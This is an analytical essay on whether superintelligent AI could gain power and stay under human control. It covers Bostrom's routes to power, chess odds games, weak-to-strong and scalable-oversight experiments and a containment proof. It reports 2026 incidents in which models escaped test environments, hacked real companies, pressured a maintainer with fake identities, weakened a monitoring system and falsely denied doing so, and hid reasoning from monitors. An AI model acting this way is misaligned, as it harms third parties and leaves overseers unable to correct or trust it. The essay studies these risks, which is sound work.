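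Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives people power over other species. He says people are going to build machines with superhuman intelligence, and will then have to keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". If he is right, a misaligned superintelligence could achieve its objectives even if everyone opposed it.

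### Where human power comes from

Bigger brains can't fully explain human dominance, although *AI risk management navigating myths and realities* (Campanella, 2024) credits it to them. People had brains of about the modern size for well over a hundred thousand years before they took up farming, and for most of that time they were no great threat to gorillas. They became dominant later, when there were far more of them and they had inherited more knowledge and could organize on a larger scale. An unarmed person alone in the forest would still be in trouble against an angry gorilla. But individual intelligence seems to have been necessary, since gorillas have had just as long to develop farming and governments and haven't done it.

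A single machine far more intelligent than any person might be enough to dominate people if human power comes mainly from individual intelligence. It would be less of a threat if numbers and inherited knowledge matter more, but AI systems can acquire both quickly. They learn from a large part of what people have written, and developers can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Russell expects general-purpose AI to remove the need for large numbers of specialists and layers of contractors, because everyone could have "an entire organization" of software agents and robots.

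The role of institutions is more reassuring, because people already run the courts, banks, armies and power stations, and a new machine would control none of them at first. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticizes writers who write as if AGI could dissolve any human institution. Still, institutions act through people, whom a machine might persuade or pay, and through computers, which it might break into.

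### Routes from intelligence to power

Bostrom calls the abilities that could give an AI power "cognitive superpowers", in a chapter that the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* summarizes. The main routes are:

- Persuasion. The AI convinces officials, employees or voters to do things it cannot do itself.
- Computer intrusion. It breaks into other people's systems to get information, money or computing power.
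- Research. It invents a weapon, a medicine or a manufacturing method that nobody else has.
- Money. It earns money by trading or selling its work, then hires people who may not know who employs them.
- Strategy. It chooses which of these to use, in what order, and when to let anyone notice.

Success on one route to power helps with the others, since stolen money can pay for research and a valuable invention can win over officials. But every route eventually requires people or machines to act in the physical world. An AI that could design a new weapon would still need somebody, or a factory it controlled, to make the weapon.

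The extreme outcome is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". The advantage is relative to what others have, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A machine's chances would therefore depend on how far ahead it was of everyone else, including other AI systems and people helped by AI.

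Ruling the world may also be harder than destroying civilization, because a ruler has to survive every later attack. An AI could end civilization and itself in a single attack without having a decisive strategic advantage. Most goals would give it a reason to avoid that outcome, but it might misjudge the consequences of its actions. The argument for catastrophic risk therefore doesn't require an AI that could rule the world.

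### Chess as a test of skill against resources

In chess, one side can start with fewer pieces, so it is possible to measure how much material a given advantage in skill is worth. The Elo rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the stronger player's lead in rating points. E is the average score that player should expect per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Solving the formula for D gives the rating lead that would explain a given average score.

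Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine far stronger than any person, and its developers have built versions that start with pieces missing. In 2024, one of these versions played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). A player rated 280 points above Lenderman would be expected to get roughly the same score with all their pieces.

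Larger handicaps reduce the stronger player's advantage. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches between the chess engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Leela won 14–2 playing without a knight and 9.5–4.5 playing without a rook, equivalent to rating leads of about 340 and 130 points. Playing without its queen, it drew a match of even faster games. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more difference. The comparison is rough because Leela's hardware improved between the knight and rook matches.

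In 2026 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive games, with Leela starting each game without its queen and the player without a knight. Jeffery Xiong eventually did it, with a total score of 20–14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) says that none of the other grandmasters and international masters who tried broke even.

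Even a weak player can beat a strong chess engine if the handicap is large enough. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life beat the engine Leela, after several attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter's explanation was that an engine with few pieces has few possible moves, so a careful beginner can check each one for danger. The post also warns that Leela's online results may overstate its strength, since people who start winning consistently tend to stop playing or choose a harder setting.

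Time to think helps people a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes an eight-game match in which Leela started without one of its knights and moved almost instantly, while Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. Lenderman had had only 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. At a tournament in Jerusalem, players had 90 minutes, while Leela played at blitz speed and without one of its rooks. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates from those games that the longer time limit adds about 600 points to a person's rating compared with three-minute games.

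Even so, Leela won 18 of the 31 Jerusalem games that it started without a rook and lost only 5. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by the chess site Lichess, while some people who played at 90 to 92 percent lost. A side with more resources can lose them through a series of small mistakes. Kaufman explains that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges, because trailing 9 to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4. Leela also practiced against programs that imitate human play, so it is good at finding positions in which people make mistakes.

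### Where the chess analogy fails

These results can't be used to calculate how large an advantage people would need over a superintelligence, because there is no way to work out how large an army is equivalent to a rook. They do show that a more skillful player can overcome a large disadvantage, but that no amount of skill is enough if the disadvantage is too large.

Chess also has fixed rules. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes a similar experiment, in which an amateur played against a handicapped Stockfish, a chess engine. Its commenters point out that in a real conflict, people who caught a rogue AI early could turn the world's militaries on it while it still relied on humans for electricity and servers. One says that intelligence would be little help against a missile heading for the AI's servers. But an AI could also break the rules, by hiding that there was a conflict or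 persuading some of its opponents to join it.

The engine also has the advantage of practice, which an AI trying to take control of the world would probably lack. Leela's handicapped versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, on a board where both players can see everything. An AI could not rehearse a takeover a million times. MIRI argues that people would have to get a superintelligence right on the first critical try, and much the same would be true of the superintelligence's first attempt to take over. It could run simulations, but they would be only as good as its knowledge of the world.

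### Persuasion

Persuasion is the best-measured route from intelligence to power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

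The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
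| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on which group that person came from. Coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

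The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted how much opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. The AI's advantage resembles what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence more than a deeper understanding of people, but an AI trying to persuade someone would have no reason to slow down.

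In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on new donations. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and £1 is not much money. An official deciding whether to shut down a data center would have more at stake, more time and colleagues to consult. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but nobody has tested that yet.

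### Computer intrusion

AI systems can already find weaknesses in important software. One of them found nearly one thousand flaws in the Linux kernel. Frontier models have also hacked into real companies, as TVW reports.

Counting such incidents is a poor way to measure ability, because a model may be capable of attacks it never attempts. The incidents also don't show how often an AI would succeed against well-prepared defenders. Intrusion would probably give an AI power sooner than persuasion would, because computers already control so much money, information and equipment.

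### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the inference from greater intelligence to greater power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

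Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A chess engine, for example, is very capable but has no power beyond the board. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who fear superintelligence expect greater capability to bring greater power more or less inevitably, so they concentrate on keeping control of very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use institutions, incentives and regulation to stop capable systems from getting that power. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

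The distinction is good, and Russell's argument doesn't account for it. People decide whether an AI can send email, spend money or operate machinery, whereas gorillas never decided what access people should have to their forests.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also explain human power differently. They point out that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors and owe their power to technology, which now includes AI. On this view, better AI makes people more powerful too. That would be true of AI that does what its users want, but people could not rely on a misaligned system to add to their abilities.

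**Adoption is slow.** Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. The last stage takes longest, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations have to change how they work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend all day answering bar exam questions. A system that is usually right may still be too unreliable to work alone.

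Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not protect people much if AI companies adopted their own systems quickly. Anthropic already reports that AI does about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision. Commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China may also push organizations past the usual obstacles, as dkalish notes. An AI that broke into computers would not need anyone to adopt it. The journalist Derek Thompson admires dkalish's essay but asks what happens if it is wrong and AI that writes its own code starts a cycle of self-improvement.

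**Some things are hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster.** In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, a machine that measured today's conditions a thousand times more accurately could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Wars and elections may be at least as hard to predict. This seriously limits long-range planning and makes a perfect scheme for taking over the world implausible. Unpredictability matters less to an AI that can watch events and change its plans faster than people can, just as the chess engine Leela can win without knowing in advance what its opponent will play.

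One objection to the idea that greater intelligence brings greater power is that the cleverest people seldom rule. Few heads of government are outstanding scientists, and brilliant people often work for less brilliant ones. This is partly because many clever people don't want to rule, and partly because "clever" here usually means good at science or examinations. A superintelligence would by definition also surpass people at persuasion, planning and judging character, the skills that bring political power. It could make ten thousand copies of itself, which no scientist can do. The objection still shows that luck, trust, family and existing wealth count for a lot, and that someone with superior abilities can live under the rule of others for a lifetime.

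Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that can be used to test their view. They expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They accepted that speed gives machines an enormous advantage in chess, but thought it irrelevant in most other areas. The persuasion experiments count against the claim about speed, because speed and volume apparently let the AI beat trained debaters. They don't refute the prediction about persuasion, since agreeing with a policy is not against anyone's interest, and people who give to charity usually want to. The experiments also compared the AI only with individuals, while Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of teams as well.

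*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI with high test scores may not be useful at work and that adoption can be slow, but argues that the essay understates how much AI could change. The disagreement is partly about what people will choose to do. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of an interview with Kapoor, even capable systems cannot wield real power without human and institutional choices. People may make those choices willingly, because an AI that can act for a company is worth more to it than one that can only advise.

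## Whether people can control something more capable than themselves

People can decide how much power to give an AI only if they can tell what it is doing and overrule it when they disagree. Many of those who worry about superintelligence doubt that this would be possible because, they argue, nobody has ever controlled an agent more capable than its controllers in nearly every domain.

People control things that outdo them in one way. A jockey rides a horse far stronger than any person, and an accountant uses a spreadsheet that adds faster than anyone could. But the jockey is better than the horse, and the accountant better than the spreadsheet, at almost everything else, including noticing that something has gone wrong.

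The claim proves less than it may seem to, because no agent has ever been more capable than people in nearly every domain, so nobody has failed to control one either. This inexperience is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including the prediction that control is impossible. It is also more worrying than usual, because the first serious mistake might be permanent.

### The nearest human cases

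Less capable people often depend on more capable ones and sometimes direct them. How closely these relationships resemble controlling a superintelligence depends on which side has broader abilities, which side can use force, and whether both sides want the same things.

| Relationship | Who has the wider ability | Who can use force | Do their interests overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young child and parent | The parent, at nearly everything | The parent | Strongly, in most families |
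| Patient and surgeon | The surgeon, but only in surgery | The state, which can punish a bad surgeon | Mostly |
| Shareholders and managers | The managers, but only in running the company | The state, through the courts | Partly |
| Voters and experts | Each expert, but only in one field | The state, whose leaders the voters choose | Partly |
| Ruler and generals | The generals, but only in war | The generals | Partly |

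A baby gets its parents to feed it, carry it and wake up several times a night, though they are better than it at nearly everything. No other relationship in the table has such a wide and general gap in ability. This example supports the hope that a much weaker party can do well if the stronger one cares about it. But the baby isn't in control, because it can't correct or dismiss a parent who neglects it. Other adults, who are as capable as the parent, have to step in. Parental care also has a long evolutionary history that no AI shares.

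A surgical patient has some control over a surgeon who knows more than they do. The patient can refuse the operation, get a second opinion and sue if it goes badly. These protections work because other surgeons know as much as the first. Similarly, shareholders hire auditors to check on managers who understand the business better than the shareholders do, and can vote out the directors. This works well enough that millions of people leave their savings in companies they couldn't run. It sometimes fails, as it did at Enron, an American energy company whose executives hid its debts until it collapsed in 2001.

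Few voters could check a central bank's model of inflation, but they can all see what food costs. They judge the experts mainly by results and can replace the politicians who appoint them. This is a reasonable way to control people who know more than you do, as long as the results appear soon enough and any damage can be reversed.

The best example for optimists is civilian control of the military. Many civilian governments have controlled their armies for generations, even though generals command far more force than a ruler does in person. One reason is that a general needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and they may refuse. Control can still fail, as it does in a coup. A superintelligence that could run copies of itself would not need soldiers' consent, but it would need people to keep supplying its electricity until it could replace them.

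In a September 2026 report quoted in NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years*, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, calls human control meaningful only when the people deciding can reliably assess the evidence, challenge the options and enforce an alternative. A baby can do none of these. Patients, shareholders, voters and rulers can often do all three, but mostly with help from other people as capable as the ones they want to control. No person could give that help against a superintelligence, though another AI might.

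Developers, however, have advantages that no patient or ruler has had. They can copy an AI, stop it, put it in the same situation hundreds of times and examine the calculations inside it. The human cases may therefore make control look harder than it would be, and they can't settle whether people could control a more capable AI.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Since no superintelligence exists, researchers test the idea on a smaller scale by having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reported an early and influential experiment at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether a strong model that learns from a weak model's flawed answers will copy the flaws or do better than its teacher. The experiment had three steps:

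1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it answer new questions. It got some of them wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

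The ceiling is the score from the third step. If the teacher gets 60 percent of the questions right, the student gets 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct answers has a PGR of 1.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap after learning from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older. When the researchers also trained GPT-4 to make confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80 percent. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because the stronger model already has much of the knowledge it needs, and the weaker model's answers, even with mistakes, indicate which part of that knowledge to use.

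Results were much worse at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, the task most like real oversight. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it. They also warned that their setup might be too easy. GPT-4's training data included a lot of text by people who were good at these tasks, but no one has written examples of superhuman work. A superhuman model would also have learned a lot about people, so it might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

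Two further limits seem at least as important. Calculating the PGR requires the correct answers, which people often won't have for superhuman work. The student in these experiments also had no reason to mislead its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, found that the results depend heavily on the quality of the teacher, including whether it is confident only when it is likely to be right. A student trained for too long on a weak teacher's answers starts to learn the teacher's mistakes as well.

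### When the stronger system resists

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) added an opponent in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In their experiments at MIT, a "Guard" model tried to catch or stop a "Houdini" model, which was usually more capable. They gave each model a general Elo rating, a chess-style score based on a public website where people compare chatbots. They also rated how well each model played each role in four games, and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating was 400 points higher than the Guard's.

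| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AIs argue for different ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the Houdini hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The chances of keeping control fall further as the gap in capability widens. Even the highest is far below what regulators accept for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues point out that American nuclear reactors must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

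These estimates already assume that overseers use a chain of AIs. People would start with a weak model they trust and have it check a slightly stronger one. If that model passed, it would check the next, and so on up to the most capable system. Each check is easier because the two models are closer in capability, but every check has to succeed. If three checks each have a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 73 percent. Adding steps therefore improves oversight up to a point and then makes it worse.

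The outcome depends on the task as well as the size of the capability gap. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Mafia, general ability improved detection more than deception. Backdoor Code favored the attackers, who gained much more from extra ability than the Guards did, mostly because stronger attackers were more likely to write a hidden flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

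Extra intelligence can also stop being useful once a task is simple enough. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one is a superintelligence. If developers could turn oversight into a task like that, a very capable AI would have no advantage over its overseers. Nobody has shown how to do this for the work that people would want a superintelligence to do.

The games are only rough models of oversight. Two real debaters might cooperate to fool the judge, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to human readers. An AI that plays an escape artist well in a story might be unable to escape in reality. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often oversight would fail today.

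There has been some progress since. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that weaker overseers, set to allow a violation rate of 10 percent, held a stronger agent to 9.7 percent in one test and 10.9 percent in another. The method's guarantee assumes that the overseers find out exactly how bad the result was after every step, which might be the hardest thing to find out with a superintelligence.

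### When checking is easier than doing

Much of the hope for oversight comes from the fact that people can often check work they couldn't have done. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some effort, but confirming that 83 times 97 does takes a few seconds. Mathematical proofs written in Lean are a more impressive example, because a simple program can check a proof that no person could have found. People don't have to trust the proof's author, and the program doesn't have to be anywhere near as intelligent as the author. If a superintelligence produced only formal proofs, people could safely use a lot of its work.

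Most valuable work is not like this. Burns and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could run the program and see whether it did what they asked, but they could not reliably tell whether it also did something else. A checker would have to examine every place where the code's author could have deliberately hidden a flaw.

Checking is also difficult when results take a long time to appear. A plan to reform a country's schools might take 15 years to succeed or fail, and by then nobody would know what would have happened without it. Outside mathematics, checkers often have no formal statement of the goal to compare the work against. Nobody can write one for "make the economy fairer", so a checker would first have to decide what counts as success.

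The Alan Turing Institute warned that people could lose real control if AI systems devised strategies that institutions could not evaluate and acted faster than organizations could respond, NDTV reported. People could insist on checking everything first, but they would have to accept slower decisions or lower measured performance. Competitors who checked less would have an advantage, at least until something went wrong.

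A common proposal is to have several AIs check each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyzes a judge who is less capable than both of its AI advisers. When the advisers disagree, the judge knows to investigate. But the analysis assumes that when they agree, the judge will nearly always accept their answer. That is sensible if the advisers make different mistakes, but it would not protect the judge from two copies of the same model, or from two models that had learned the same error from similar training.

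### What the containment proof shows

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use mathematics to argue that people could not strictly contain a superintelligence. They assume that it could run any program that an ideal computer could run, on input as complicated as the state of the world. To contain it strictly, people would have to simulate what it was going to do, which they argue is impossible in theory as well as in practice.

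The argument builds on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a perfect harm checker could determine whether running any given program would ever hurt people. Someone could then take a program that hurts nobody while it runs and add an instruction to do something harmful as soon as it finishes. The new program would be harmful if and only if the original one finishes, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, a perfect harm checker can't exist.

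The logic is sound, but the conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. The proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer for *every* program. Developers only need to know whether the program they have built is safe, and people can prove many particular programs safe. A checker could also reject every program it could not prove safe. It would reject some harmless and useful programs but never approve a harmful one.

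The proof also has little to do with intelligence. The same limit applies to ordinary software, yet people write reliable programs for aircraft. The proof does not show that people could not switch a superintelligence off or restrict what it was connected to. A serious practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to prove much about the behavior of a model with billions of adjustable numbers. But that results from how developers build AI today, and better methods might change it.

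### The incidents of summer 2026

Developers have already had trouble controlling systems much less capable than a superintelligence. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) points out that Hugging Face announced the breach before anyone knew who was responsible, and OpenAI then had to admit that its own models were. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk (2026).

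Amodei describes the models as a "swarm" of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But he thinks a more capable swarm with the same aims could have caused a catastrophe, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that the models had not tried to escape. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with the company running the tests. One of the models recognized that it was on the open internet and stopped. MeriTalk reported that Meta also acknowledged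 that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tests frontier models, found another case when it asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After failing at first, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The attempt failed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and decided to run later tests without it, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*.

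AISI and Anthropic then tried to find out why it had happened. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but it attacked just as often. It sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the model often wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated but never mistook simulated targets for real ones, a pattern AISI calls "motivated reasoning".

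In October, two OpenAI agents doing routine coding tasks weakened an internal system that the company uses to detect misbehavior. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and one later incorrectly denied what it had done. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* says the company is making it harder for models to disable monitoring, but doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" for the behavior.

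### Carelessness or inability?

Carelessness explains much of this. Anthropic and Meta did not know that their tests were connected to the internet, and AISI chose to connect its own. Anthropic also said that testers had switched off the safeguards it uses in models for general release. Better instructions sometimes helped. In separate AISI tests with no real targets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the rate fell substantially when AISI told the model that anything not on its list was off limits.

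But carelessness mostly explains how the models reached real systems, not why they attacked them. Better isolation would have prevented the harm without changing what the models tried to do. Mythos 5 had clear information and ignored it. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Security expert Bruce Schneier told CBS News that such systems show "genie behavior", granting wishes in ways nobody expected or wanted. Developers can't yet reliably prevent this.

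In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) criticizes companies for responding to the summer's incidents mainly by locking systems down. She argues that the companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do. The Hugging Face case supports her, since OpenAI's own checks should have caught the attack before its victim did.

None of the models in these incidents was more capable than people in nearly every domain, and people found out what the models had done and stopped it. The incidents therefore don't show that people could not control a superintelligence, but they are evidence against assuming that companies will use the best available precautions. Even if control is possible in principle, companies with tired staff and deadlines will have to carry it out.

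### Models are getting harder to monitor

Developers now commonly use one AI to monitor another. The monitor reviews the agent's actions and often its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This text can reveal a bad plan in advance, but it is useful only if the model needs to write its reasoning down and does so honestly.

In May 2026, AISI judged that existing oversight methods still worked well for most purposes. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. One is already visible in frontier models, which are increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. The experts disagreed about others, including whether developers will replace models' written reasoning with calculations that people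 can't read.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by December, many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The table shows three of the changes that AISI and OpenAI measured.

| What the testers measured | Earlier models | Later models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a model could alter its written reasoning when told to | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | Financial Express |
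| Hardest mathematics problems solved with no written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) | 凤凰网 |
| Attempts to leave a weakly protected simulated environment that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) | 凤凰网 |

The first change happened very quickly. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a March study in which 13 models from several companies managed to alter their reasoning in at most 15.4 percent of cases. This ability is a concern because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also leave out something a monitor should see. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that somebody was watching. But AISI found that models still had difficulty leaving out particular content when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.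 AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the 45 percent figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model got out unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI was testing a version without its safeguards, and the monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning. The monitor still caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions. A newer model, which AISI did not identify, succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts, so the success rate has not risen with every new model.

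A model can become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious misalignment warnings as its predecessor, Financial Express reported. That is encouraging, but if some of the warnings depended on reading the model's reasoning, the drop might be partly because there was much less reasoning to read.

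A similar difficulty arises when models can tell they are being tested, because their good behavior then reveals less about how they behave otherwise. A model that mistakes the real world for a test is also dangerous, as Mythos 5 showed. In its essay on perplexity, OpenAI says to expect that models will get even better at recognizing when they are being evaluated or trained, and that the main methods of checking their alignment will become less reliable.

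None of this is inevitable, because developers decide how their models reason and what they reward in training. AISI thinks monitoring is still worthwhile but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, according to 凤凰网. The Alan Turing Institute wants developers to design monitorability into their models or build it alongside them. Its report also describes the AI "kill switch" as a metaphor rather than proven engineering, and says scientists still have to establish whether anyone can safely shut down a system already in use (Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*).

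### Could capability outrun oversight?

AISI gave its overall view in a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on November 30. He read part of it to a parliamentary committee. The institute believes that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remains "highly uncertain". Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the letter's statement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

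One reason is the amount of work that AI now does. According to a summary of the letter by Inc. Russia, a business news site, if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can review, companies will have to give the checking to other AIs, and errors that those miss could affect the next generation of models. Safety testers were already struggling in July, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described how the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power were limiting their work.

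Slowing the growth of capability might not be enough to keep AI under human control. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) includes a mathematical example in which AI labor moves steadily from improving capability to improving oversight. By the time capability has grown a hundredfold, 90 percent of the labor goes to oversight. There is no intelligence explosion, but oversight still falls behind capability. In the long run, oversight grows only about as fast as the square root of capability, so another hundredfold increase in capability brings roughly a tenfold improvement in oversight.

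This happens because the example assumes that advances in oversight very quickly become harder to find. With a more favorable assumption, oversight could keep up. Nobody has measured how quickly oversight research gets harder, and the paper suggests doing so. Comparing oversight with capability as two numbers is also a simplification, because oversight might not need to grow as fast as capability if checking work stays easier than doing it.

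AISI acknowledges that it does not know when AI development will speed up, or by how much. Inc. Russia reports that shortages of computing power and training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of AISI's evidence also comes from the companies' assessments of themselves. Those are good reasons for the institute to call itself highly uncertain, but they mostly concern how fast capability will grow. They don't show that people could oversee a much more capable system once it arrived, and evidence for that is still missing.

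## What it means for people to remain in charge

Suppose the evidence eventually arrives, and somebody builds a superintelligence that does what people ask of it. OpenAI warned in its November statement that even if developers make AI perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", but it gave no argument for this. Whether OpenAI is right depends on what it means to be in control, or in charge.

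### Four meanings of "in charge"

A person can be in charge of a decision in at least four ways:

- They have the legal right to make it.
- They understand the options well enough to choose between them.
- They can refuse what somebody else proposes.
- They can reverse the decision later.

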